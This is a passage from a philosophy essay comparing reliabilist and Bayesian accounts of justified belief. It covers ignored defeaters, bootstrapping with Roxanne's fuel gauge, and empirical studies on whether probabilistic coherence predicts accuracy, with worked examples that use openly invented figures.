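Lotteries also show that a low base rate does not always make a reliable report untrustworthy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a newspaper misprints the winning number in one lottery out of 1,000, that every wrong number is equally likely to appear in a misprint, and that the newspaper reports that your ticket has won. Your chance of winning was one in a million, but the chance of the newspaper wrongly printing your number was only about one in a billion. Conditionalizing on the report therefore gives you a credence of about 0.999 that you have won, which is also how often the newspaper's reports are right. The detector, by contrast, has only two possible readings, so every mistake it makes about a good widget is a "Defect" reading. Its average reliability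 is misleading because its errors are concentrated in one kind of output, while the newspaper's are spread over a million numbers.

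## Ignored evidence and instruments that vouch for themselves

When Jones believes a "Defect" reading, she neglects something she already knew about the factory. People can also ignore evidence they get after forming a belief, or count the same evidence twice. Either way, every process they use may be reliable even though their total evidence does not support the belief.

### The curator's warning

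Beddor describes a gallery visitor, Art, who sees what looks like a blue sculpture and believes that it is blue. The curator tells him that it is a white sculpture under disguised blue lights. Art ignores her and keeps his belief. His belief is true, because the curator has confused the sculpture with another one.

Art has excellent eyesight and the light is normal, so his belief comes from a reliable process. But suppose, with invented figures, that his credence in "blue" was 0.95 before the curator spoke. He thinks that she had a probability of 0.01 of giving this warning if the sculpture was blue, and 0.9 if it was not. Then:

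P(blue | warning) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.17

Art should now think that the sculpture is probably not blue. If his credence stays at 0.95, he has failed to conditionalize.

Beddor acknowledges that this diagnosis depends on Art's priors. If Art had always thought that curators say such things at random, he would consider the warning equally likely whether or not his belief was true, and conditionalizing would leave his credence at 0.95. We might still criticize him, but only for his opinion of curators.

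Beddor also wants a reliabilist explanation of Art's mistake. His theorems imply that someone who fails to conditionalize on true and transparent evidence either did not update in the most reliable way available or did not start with the most reliable priors. This is a mild criticism, since hardly anyone starts with the most reliable priors. It may also misidentify Art's mistake. Suppose the sculpture is blue in every situation close to Art's own. The most reliable prior then gives "blue" a credence of 1, and the curator's warning cannot lower it. In that case, ignoring her was the most reliable response, and Art's only mistake was thinking beforehand that such a warning would be good evidence. To avoid this verdict, we have to count situations where a visitor hears a similar warning and the sculpture really is white.

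### Could he have used a better process?

Reliabilists can also reply that Art's process changes when the curator speaks. At first he uses vision, and then he uses vision while ignoring testimony that it is misleading him. If his credences match the frequencies, people who do this in cases like his are right only 17% of the time.

Beddor doubts that this reply works in general. Most people would still say that Art believes the sculpture is blue because he saw it. If we include only the causes of his belief when we describe his process, the ignored warning may not belong in the description, because failing to react to something is arguably not a cause. *Reliabilism and Defeat* (2025) discusses the further difficulty that nobody can see *that* a sculpture is blue unless it is blue. If we describe Art's process as seeing that the sculpture is blue, the process can never produce a false belief,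 even if we add "while ignoring a curator".

Goldman's condition about defeaters makes a new description unnecessary. Believing curators is usually reliable, and if Art had believed this one, he would have given up his belief about the sculpture. But Beddor gives two counterexamples to the condition.

In the first, Dina sees a red sculpture, and Steph, a member of the museum staff, tells her it is a white one under red lights. The curator, Cora, immediately explains that Steph is thinking of a different exhibit. Dina again seems justified in trusting her eyes. But she could still have relied on Steph's testimony, a reliable process that would have made her give up her belief. Goldman's condition therefore implies that she is still unjustified.

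In the second, Harry sees a tree in good light. He is very good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger, a sceptic in 1975, would have advised people to believe. If Harry used this ability, he would realize that Unger would have told him to suspend judgement about the tree, and he would obey because he admires Unger. But he has no reason to consult Unger's opinion, so his belief that there is a tree seems justified. BonJour's example of Cecil and the crystal ball raises the same problem. We could add that a process counts only if the person *should* have used it, but then we would need to explain "should" without appealing to justification.

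*Reliabilism and Defeat* objects that Goldman's condition demands the best process when a good one should be enough. Consider a teacher who has evidence about all 40 of her students, 34 of whom are doing well. She thinks about ten of them at random, notes that nine are doing well, and concludes that the class is going well. This seems a good shortcut. Suppose that if she had considered five more students, they would have been the other five who are struggling. With only nine out of 15 doing well, she would have suspended judgement. It is hard to believe that this makes her actual conclusion unjustified.

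Beddor's own proposal explains justification in terms of reasons. A person has a reason to believe something if a reliable process available to her would lead from her current state to that belief. A defeater is a reason to think that the belief is false or that her reason for it does not indicate the truth. To handle defeaters that are themselves defeated, Beddor borrows a procedure from John Pollock. Every reason starts "in" at level 0. At each later level, a reason is in unless a reason that was in at the previous level defeats it. A belief is justified if the reason behind it is in at every level from some point on.

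| Dina's reason | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sculpture looks red | In | Out | In |
| Steph's warning | In | Out | Out |
| Cora's correction | In | In | In |

Harry causes no trouble, because Unger's advice suggests neither that there is no tree nor that Harry's eyes are misleading him.

*Reliabilism and Defeat* questions whether evidence divides neatly into reasons like this. If a friend gives you an excuse for missing your birthday party, that is evidence that she wanted to come. If she later gives you a different excuse, the two together suggest that she didn't want to. A Bayesian can handle this easily by conditionalizing on both excuses at once. Beddor sees some merit in the complaint that a theory of reasons gives probabilities too small a role, which is partly why he also developed his theory of credences.

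### The view that nothing is lost

A more radical reply, from Lasonen-Aarnio's *Unreasonable Knowledge* (2010), is that people like Art can keep their knowledge despite the warning, even though they follow a bad policy. Her argument relies on *safety*. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have held a similar false one. Art's belief was safe when he formed it. Simply keeping it introduces no new risk of error, provided the sculpture could not easily have been another colour.

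Her example of Fred makes this view harder to accept. Fred puts one red ball and one black ball into a bag. He then draws a ball 10,000 times, putting it back each time, and it is always red. Suppose he began with a credence of one in a million that he had mistaken a second red ball for a black one. Each red draw doubles the odds that both balls are red, so his credence in this should be about 0.5 after 20 draws and 0.999 after 30. On Lasonen-Aarnio's view, Fred can ignore all 10,000 draws and still know that the bag contains a black ball.

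Baker-Hytch and Benton, in *Defeatism Defeated*, also argue against the requirement that knowledge have no defeaters. They think much of the requirement's appeal comes from a different norm, that people should believe only what they know.

*Reliabilism and Defeat* gives two good reasons to resist these views. First, if Art is still justified in believing the sculpture is blue, he can apparently infer that the curator is mistaken without doing anything to check. Second, we can never attend to all our evidence. If ignoring new evidence against a belief leaves it justified, ignoring evidence one already has should too. People could then justify a belief by looking only at the evidence in its favour.

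### Judging the whole state of mind

The paper's own proposal starts with an example of two scientists on Mars, Una and Bianca, who have a reliable thermometer. They measure the temperature and believe the result. Bianca then takes a second measurement, which disagrees with the first, and ignores it.

*Reliabilism and Defeat* first suggests comparing each belief with others from states of mind with similar histories, including any evidence the person ignored. Una's belief is then compared with the beliefs of people who have one reading, and those beliefs are mostly true. Bianca's is compared with the beliefs of people who ignore the second of two conflicting readings, and only about half of those are true.

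But this makes it too easy to *gain* justification. Suppose a man believes that a remark was stupid because he dislikes the speaker. He then learns excellent reasons to think it was stupid, and ignores them. People who have such reasons and hold such beliefs are mostly right, so the suggestion implies that his prejudiced belief has become justified.

The final version therefore requires a belief to be reliable both given what caused it and given the person's whole state of mind. Bianca's belief is reliable only in the first way and the prejudiced man's only in the second. The two kinds of reliability must also have roughly the same explanation. For example, someone might expect a coin to land heads half the time because he thinks it is fair, and then see it alternate perfectly between heads and tails. His evidence still supports his expectation, but not for the reason he has in mind.

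This account gives plausible verdicts in all these cases without requiring anyone to use the best possible process. Its main weakness is that the idea of a shared explanation is vague. It also needs two measures of similarity, so it faces two versions of the generality problem.

Reliabilism has an advantage over Bayesianism in some cases where a person has reason to doubt her own reasoning. Suppose a pilot correctly calculates from her dials that she has enough fuel to reach New York. Flight control then warns her that she is at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can impair her arithmetic without her noticing. She should surely become less confident. But if the dial readings logically guarantee that she has enough fuel, coherence requires a credence of 1 given those readings, with or without the warning, so conditionalizing on the warning changes nothing. A reliabilist can point out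 that pilots who receive such warnings often calculate incorrectly. A pilot who ignores the warning could therefore satisfy the Bayesian rules of coherence and conditionalization while forming her belief unreliably.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge

In 2000, Jonathan Vogel described the best-known example of counting evidence twice, as an objection to reliabilism. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence about whether it works. On Monday she sees that it reads "Full" and concludes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs she infers that the gauge was right that day. She does the same every day until Friday, and then concludes from the gauge's perfect record that it is reliable.

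Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. It seems worthless, yet a reliabilist apparently has to approve of each step. Roxanne's eyes and the gauge are both reliable. Combining two true beliefs cannot produce a false one, and generalizing from a good record is usually reliable. Titelbaum shows in *Tell Me You Love Me* that Roxanne does not even need to generalize. If she knew that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could reach her conclusion after one reading.

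We can use invented figures to see what Roxanne should conclude. Suppose that the tank is full on half the days, independently of other days, and that the gauge reads either "Full" or "Not full". A reliable gauge is always right, and an unreliable one reads at random. Roxanne starts with a credence of 0.5 that her gauge is reliable.

| What happens on one day | Probability if reliable | Probability if unreliable |
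|---|---|---|
| Tank full, reads "Full" | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Tank full, reads "Not full" | 0 | 0.25 |
| Tank not full, reads "Full" | 0 | 0.25 |
| Tank not full, reads "Not full" | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Adding the first and third rows shows that a "Full" reading has a probability of 0.5 whether or not the gauge is reliable. The same is true of "Not full". The readings are therefore no evidence about the gauge, and after five of them Roxanne's credence that it is reliable should still be 0.5.

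The first and last rows show the probability that the gauge *matches* the tank, which is 1 if the gauge is reliable and 0.5 if it is not. If Roxanne checked the tank with a dipstick on five days and found a match each time, the odds that the gauge was reliable would double five times, to 32 to 1, and her credence should be 0.97. She mistakenly treats five readings as if they were five successful checks.

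### The No Feedback principle

Jonathan Weisberg's *No Feedback* principle, proposed in 2010, rules out Roxanne's argument. It applies when someone draws intermediate conclusions from some premises and then uses those conclusions to argue for a final one. According to the principle, the argument fails if the premises do not make the final conclusion probable enough without the intermediate ones. Roxanne's premises are the gauge readings, and her intermediate conclusions are about the tank. The readings alone leave the probability of her final conclusion, that the gauge is reliable, at 0.5, so her argument fails.

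Beddor shows that this follows from conditionalization. If all that Roxanne learns during the week is the five readings, then:

credence on Saturday that the gauge is reliable = credence on Sunday that it is reliable, given the five readings

Here Sunday is the day before she begins. The right-hand side does not include her conclusions about the tank, so they cannot raise her credence any further.

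The derivation, like the verdict on Norman, depends on what counts as evidence. If a reliable gauge could make the fact that the tank is full part of her evidence, she would conditionalize on that fact as well as the reading, and after five days her credence would be 0.97. A Bayesian who finds this absurd has to explain why an unchecked gauge cannot provide such evidence.

The philosopher David Barnett holds that it is wrong to rely on a questionable source about anything, and that relying on it about its own reliability is just a special case. Roxanne's case supports this view. After Monday's reading, her credence that the tank is full should be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is too low for belief. So she already makes a mistake in believing that the tank is full, before she draws any conclusion about the gauge. But bootstrapping is a separate mistake. If she had started with a credence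 of 0.9 that the gauge is reliable, her credence in a full tank should have been 0.95, high enough for belief. The readings would still have given her no reason to trust the gauge more than she did at first.

Titelbaum offers a different explanation of what is wrong with bootstrapping. He compares Roxanne to a king who wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he is a ladies' man and convincing inventions if he is not. The stories happen to be true, but the king learns nothing about the jester's love life from them. Titelbaum calls this a *no-lose investigation*, because the king knows in advance that it cannot count against the hypothesis but would count in its favour if the hypothesis were true and he were justified in believing the stories.

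Conditionalization rules out such investigations if the evidence is transparent. A person's present credence must then equal the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If Roxanne's credence would rise to 0.97 with a reliable gauge and stay at 0.5 with an unreliable one, the average would be about 0.73, which is higher than her present credence of 0.5.

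### When a source can test itself

In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp (2013) think that Weisberg rejects too much. They argue that modest restrictions, drawn from an older debate in the philosophy of science, are enough to stop arguments like Roxanne's.

An instrument's readings can sometimes be evidence about its reliability. Suppose Roxanne knows that nobody has used or refilled the car all week. A reliable gauge must then give the same reading every day, but a random one has only a 1 in 16 chance of doing so over five days. If the readings agree, her credence that the gauge is reliable should rise from 0.5 to 0.94, even without checking the tank with a dipstick. This test is worthwhile because the gauge could have failed it, though she should also consider that the gauge might be stuck. Titelbaum excludes evidence of this kind by supposing that her brother drives the car or adds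 fuel every day. The parked-car inference does not violate No Feedback, because the readings themselves support her conclusion.

Perception is much harder to test without relying on it. We can check sight against touch, but we cannot check all our senses against something else. Cohen (2010) presents this as a puzzle in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*. We seem to need justification for thinking perception reliable before we can trust it, but we also seem able to learn that it is reliable only by using it.

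Reliabilists reject the first claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes William Alston's view that perception's track record can justify our belief that perception is reliable, even though we rely on perception to establish that record. This reasoning is hard to distinguish from Roxanne's. In *Bootstrap and rollback*, Kallestrup argues that recent attempts to accept knowledge gained by bootstrapping fail.

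According to Titelbaum, Cohen argued in 2002 that a theory permits bootstrapping whenever it lets people gain justified beliefs from a source without already being justified in thinking it reliable. Several rivals of reliabilism also allow this. James Van Cleve replied in 2003 that any theory that avoids bootstrapping is vulnerable to scepticism, because it becomes unclear how we could start trusting our senses.

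Roger White used probability to argue that the trust has to come first. Suppose that before Art looks at the sculpture, his credence is 0.20 that it is blue and will look blue, 0.01 that it is white but lit to look blue, and 0.79 that it will not look blue. When it looks blue, he discards the last possibility and rescales the others, which gives him a credence of about 0.95 that it is blue. But his credence that it is *not* a white sculpture lit to look blue has fallen from 0.99 to about 0.95. Whatever the figures, seeing the sculpture look blue cannot make the trick-lighting hypothesis less likely, because that hypothesis predicts that it will look blue. So if Art is justified in dismissing trick lighting, his justification cannot come from his experience of the sculpture.

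In *Entitlement*, Burge rejects the charges that views like his lead to bootstrapping and that they conflict with Bayesian principles. He distinguishes justification, which rests on reasons, from *entitlement*, a kind of warrant that does not. He holds that we are entitled to beliefs formed directly from perception, so we need no argument that our senses are reliable. Someone sympathetic to this view can accept White's arithmetic and agree that Art needed a high credence that there was no trick lighting, but perhaps he did not need reasons for it. An objective Bayesian could similarly say that any reasonable ur-prior includes some trust in one's senses. She would then have to explain why it would be unreasonable for Roxanne to start out trusting her gauge in the same way.

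### Irrational, unreliable or both?

Art leaves out a piece of evidence and Roxanne uses the same evidence twice. Both are irrational by Bayesian standards, because their final credences differ from what their earlier credences supported, given everything they had learned.

Whether such methods are also unreliable depends on where they are used. Roxanne's method would lead her to conclude that any gauge is reliable, so it is right exactly as often as gauges are reliable. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* defends reliabilism by denying that it permits bootstrapping at all. This is easy to accept if half of all gauges are unreliable, since the method is then right only half the time, but much harder if nearly all gauges work.

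| Share of gauges that are reliable | Average Brier score if she stays at 0.5 | Average Brier score if she bootstraps to 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.25 | 0.01 |

In a world where 99% of gauges are reliable, bootstrapping makes Roxanne much more accurate, and her conclusion comes from a method that is nearly always right. Her case resembles Smith's at the widget factory, except that he knows how rare defects are. Roxanne doesn't know how common reliable gauges are, so her readings still give her no reason to become more confident.

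The same could be true of Art if, unknown to visitors, the curators in his city tend to give this warning about sculptures that really are blue. Ignoring the warnings would then be a reliable policy, but Art would have no more reason to adopt it than Norman has to trust his hunches.

Beddor is right that Art and Roxanne both fall short of the reliabilist ideal, but the way they fall short may have little to do with their mistakes. Where nearly all gauges work, Roxanne's least reliable opinion is her original credence of 0.5, which bootstrapping happens to correct.

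## Whether incoherent judges are less accurate

Psychologists have studied whether people with incoherent judgements tend to be less accurate. If they do, even a reliabilist who rejects the Bayesian theorems has a practical reason to care about coherence.

### Coherence and correspondence

Psychologists often follow Kenneth Hammond in separating two kinds of standards for judgement. *Coherence* criteria concern how a person's judgements fit with each other by the rules of logic or probability, while *correspondence* criteria concern how well they fit the world. The probability axioms are a coherence criterion, and reliability, calibration and the Brier score are correspondence criteria.

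*How Bad Is Incoherence?*, by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, uses an example about HIV to show how far coherence and accuracy can diverge. The last column is not in the original paper.

| Credence that HIV causes AIDS | Credence that it does not | Coherent? | Total Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | Yes | 1.96 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | No | 0.0001 |

The coherent opinion is wrong. A similar view in the South African government delayed a treatment programme, which by one estimate led to some 330,000 deaths.

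The accuracy-dominance theorem still applies to the person in the second row, but she would gain very little by becoming coherent. If someone's credences in p and not-p add up to 1 + d, moving to the nearest coherent pair lowers her total Brier score by d²/2, whether or not p is true. For her, the reduction is 0.00004. For Cleo, whose credences about her train added up to 1.2, it is 0.02. Being confident of the wrong answer can add up to 2 to the score, so a small incoherence matters much less than a large factual error.

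### Rules of thumb that ignore evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who in 1955 wanted a theory of rational behaviour suited to the information and computing power that people actually have. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed this idea by studying *heuristics*, rules of thumb that use only part of the available evidence.

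Dusi, in *Reliabilist Epistemology Meets Bounded Rationality*, explains their best-known heuristic, *take-the-best*, with the task of deciding which of two companies is more creditworthy. The person deciding has several yes-or-no cues, such as whether a company is efficient. A cue's *validity* is how often it points to the right company when it distinguishes between them. A thorough method adds up the validities of each company's positive cues and chooses the company with the higher total. Take-the-best goes through the cues from most to least valid, stops at the first one that favours one company, and chooses that company.

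Suppose company A has only the most important of four cues, and company B has only the other three. With invented weights, the two methods sometimes agree:

| Weights of the four cues | A's total | B's total | Adding up the cues | Take-the-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1 | 0.875 | Chooses A | Chooses A |
| 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 1 | 1.8 | Chooses B | Chooses A |

In the first row, each cue outweighs all the less important ones together, so cues further down the list can't change the answer. Dusi reports that no method of adding up weighted cues can beat take-the-best in environments like this. Take-the-best is sometimes more accurate than those methods, because people have to estimate the weights from limited samples, and a simpler method is less sensitive to random errors in the estimates. Other heuristics have also done well in real tasks. One that relies only on which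 players people recognise can predict Wimbledon results better than experts or the official rankings.

These results show that ignoring evidence can be harmless, which challenges the view that good reasoners must use everything they know. They are less informative about coherence. Take-the-best chooses a company without assigning any probabilities, so a person who uses it need not violate the probability axioms.

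### The search for costs

Arkes and colleagues looked more directly for evidence that incoherence leaves people worse off. They began with the *money pump*, in which a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A keeps paying to swap one for another. They found 107 articles on the subject, but none described a real person being repeatedly exploited this way.

They also found 1,036 articles on preference reversals, as when someone chooses one lottery ticket over another but puts a higher price on the one she rejected. Only four tested whether the reversals cost people money, and in those, people mostly learned to avoid the losses. In one experiment, the rate of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds of trading that exploited them.

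Finally, Arkes and colleagues asked about 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Respondents mentioned ten studies, but Arkes and colleagues thought only one deserved a closer look. Its participants placed hypothetical bets as though two things were more likely to be true together than one of them alone.

Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence that incoherence harms people is not evidence that it is harmless, since hardly anyone had looked. Most of these studies are about preferences, not credences. The people who stopped reversing their preferences presumably stopped because the reversals were costing them money.

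A study by Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) is more relevant to Bayesians. They asked 125 academics, almost all economists, to estimate how common prostate cancer is, how accurate a screening test is for men with and without it, and how likely a man who tests positive is to have it. Bayes' theorem determines the last figure from the others, so the researchers could check whether each person's estimates were consistent. They could also compare the estimates with the medical evidence. According to Arkes and colleagues, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was exactly zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

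Someone's estimates can be consistent and still inaccurate. Someone who thinks that half of all men have prostate cancer, and that the test is right 90% of the time both for men who have it and for men who don't, should think a man who tests positive has a 90% chance of having it. If he does, his estimates are perfectly consistent, but they start from a figure that is far too high. Still, this is one study of one topic, and with 125 people the true correlation could be as high as about 0.18. Berg and colleagues also found that men's beliefs about the test did not explain whether they reported taking it. Because the men do not seem to have acted on their beliefs, the study provides little evidence about whether inconsistent beliefs lead to worse decisions.

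### Using coherence to improve forecasts

Other researchers have found that incoherence is useful for predicting who is wrong. They usually measure a person's incoherence by the distance between her credences and the closest coherent ones.

In 2013, Christopher Karvetski and his colleagues applied this method to 58 psychology students, who judged four related statements on each of 60 topics. One topic was whether Neil Armstrong or Buzz Aldrin was the first man on the moon. In an invented example, a student has a credence of 0.7 in Armstrong, 0.3 in Aldrin, and 0.7 that it was one or the other. The last figure should be the sum of the first two. Changing her credences to the closest coherent ones, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8, lowers her total Brier score from 0.27 to 0.24, even though her credence in Armstrong becomes less accurate. If Aldrin had been first, her score would have fallen by the same amount.

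Corrections like this always improve a person's total Brier score, so no experiment is needed to show that they work. But whether coherent people know more is an empirical question. To test it, researchers average a group's opinions, giving more weight to its more coherent members. Under one formula, the student above would get about 18% of the weight of someone perfectly coherent. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* reports improvements of up to 30% over a simple average in the 2013 studies.

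Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed these data together with answers from 2,858 people to a statistical puzzle. The puzzle gave some probabilities about two species of turtle, and people had to judge other probabilities that follow from them by Bayes' theorem. Collins and colleagues corrected everyone's credences before weighting them, so any further improvement had to come from the weights. Weighting by coherence reduced the average error by up to 21.4% for the general knowledge questions and 38.0% for the puzzle, compared with equal weights.

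The researchers suggest different explanations for the two tasks. In the puzzle, people get the right answer by following the rules of probability. In the general knowledge task, coherence is a sign of knowledge. Someone who knows that Armstrong was the first person on the moon will be certain that it was Armstrong, that it was not Aldrin, and that it was one of the two. Her answers are coherent even if she never thinks about probability. This would explain why weighting people's answers by coherence worked better when related statements were spread far apart. People could no longer make their answers fit together by remembering what they had said, so those who stayed coherent were more likely to know the facts.

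But coherence is an imperfect sign of knowledge. In the general knowledge task, a person's coherence on other topics did little to predict her accuracy on a given one. In the puzzle, four people answered 0.5 to everything, which made them perfectly coherent, and giving them a high weight made some groups less accurate. Collins and colleagues also measured error by plain distance, which rewards people for being more certain than their evidence warrants. Since the most coherent people were often certain, this may have exaggerated the benefit for general knowledge, although the 2013 analysis used the Brier score.

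In one experiment, 50 British intelligence analysts judged how likely a man was to belong to each of four tribes, using population figures and 12 facts about him. Their credences added up to 1.54 on average in one group and 1.77 in another. Adjusting the credences to add up to 1 reduced the average error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. But the same correction reduced the error of randomly generated numbers by about as much, from 0.33 to 0.21, so the improvement does not show that the analysts had hidden knowledge. Giving more weight to the more coherent analysts was slightly less accurate than taking a simple average.

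Some evidence also links coherence to forecasting skill in general. Early studies found no consistent correlation, but Collins and colleagues argue that these studies were too small and let opposite errors cancel out. For instance, if someone's credences in p and not-p add up to 1.2 on one question and 0.8 on the next, she is incoherent both times but looks coherent on average. They cite later work in which "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% in a large geopolitical tournament, did better than other forecasters on tests of coherence.

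In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) developed a questionnaire to measure how coherent people's probability judgments are. They note recent evidence that more coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy. Skill at Bayesian reasoning and attention to base rates predicted accuracy even after controlling for general intelligence. This suggests that people who understand probability make better forecasts, though they may also be more careful or better informed.

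### Why both sets of results can be right

Much of the apparent conflict disappears because the accuracy theorem compares an incoherent person only with a corrected version of herself, not with other people. The economists with consistent views about cancer screening may have been less accurate than their inconsistent colleagues because they knew less about cancer.

The amount of incoherence matters too. If someone's credences in four exclusive possibilities add up to 1.77, correcting them lowers the total Brier score by at least 0.15. If they add up to 1.1, the guaranteed improvement is only 0.0025. Correcting the analysts' credences was worthwhile because they were so far from coherent, but many everyday inconsistencies may be too small to notice.

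Financial losses also depend on the environment in a way that losses of accuracy do not. Few people meet bookmakers who know their credences, so it is unsurprising that Arkes and colleagues found no money pumps.

### Reliabilism for limited reasoners

Some philosophers think epistemology should start from evidence of this kind. Bishop and Trout (2008) propose in *Strategic Reliabilism* that excellent reasoning is efficient reasoning that leads reliably to true beliefs about things that matter. They also want a method to be *robust*, meaning that it works across many kinds of problems, including any kinds a person can tell apart before using it. For example, we might stop trusting our vision about colours under artificial light, where it is less reliable. Jones's habit of believing her detector would also do badly by this standard, because most "Defect" readings are wrong and she can see that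 a reading is "Defect" before she believes it.

Bishop and Trout count the time that reasoning takes against it, which is a reason not to try to be fully coherent. Arkes and colleagues note that checking n beliefs in pairs takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 11,175 for 150 beliefs. Those comparisons would still miss some conflicts, since three beliefs can be inconsistent together even when no two of them conflict.

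The time it would take to make one's credences coherent is often better spent on something else. People tend to underestimate how long a project will take when they add up the time for each step. Bishop and Trout advise them to start instead from how long similar projects have taken. An optimistic planner can make this mistake with perfectly coherent credences, because the mistake comes from using the wrong evidence.

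Ram Neta objects that time and importance are practical matters, and that only reliability should count in epistemology. Bishop and Trout reply that someone who reasoned reliably about nothing but the distance between his shoelaces would then be as good a reasoner as Darwin. This is a fair point about good reasoners, but it doesn't tell us which beliefs are justified, and they offer no theory of that. They say that if their recommendations conflict with our intuitions, we should reject the intuitions. They would apparently have to call Norman's clairvoyance an excellent way to find out where the President is, since it is quick and almost always right.

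Goldman listed failing to consider all one's relevant evidence as an example of an unreliable process, but take-the-best does this and can still be accurate. Dusi therefore proposes that a belief is rational in an environment if and only if the process that formed it is reliable there under normal conditions. Beliefs formed by take-the-best are then rational where the most important cues outweigh the rest, and irrational elsewhere.

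This fits the evidence about heuristics better than a single verdict for all environments, but it has two weaknesses. First, although adding up the cues usually beats take-the-best in the less favourable environments, take-the-best may still be reliable there, since a method that is right 75% of the time can lose to one that is right 80% of the time. Second, a person may be unable to tell which kind of environment she is in, so her belief could change from rational to irrational without any change in her evidence, like the belief of the inspector who moved to a different factory. Dusi accepts that the theory implies that Norman's beliefs are rational, and leaves that problem for others.

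Data about accuracy cannot settle the dispute between reliabilists and Bayesians either. If a very large study found that coherent and incoherent people were equally accurate, a reliabilist could conclude that coherence has little to do with justification. But a Bayesian could still say that each incoherent person had failed to adopt credences that she could have known were more accurate. If the study instead found that coherent people were much more accurate, that would be a good reason to teach probability, but Norman's hunches would still be right 99% of the time.
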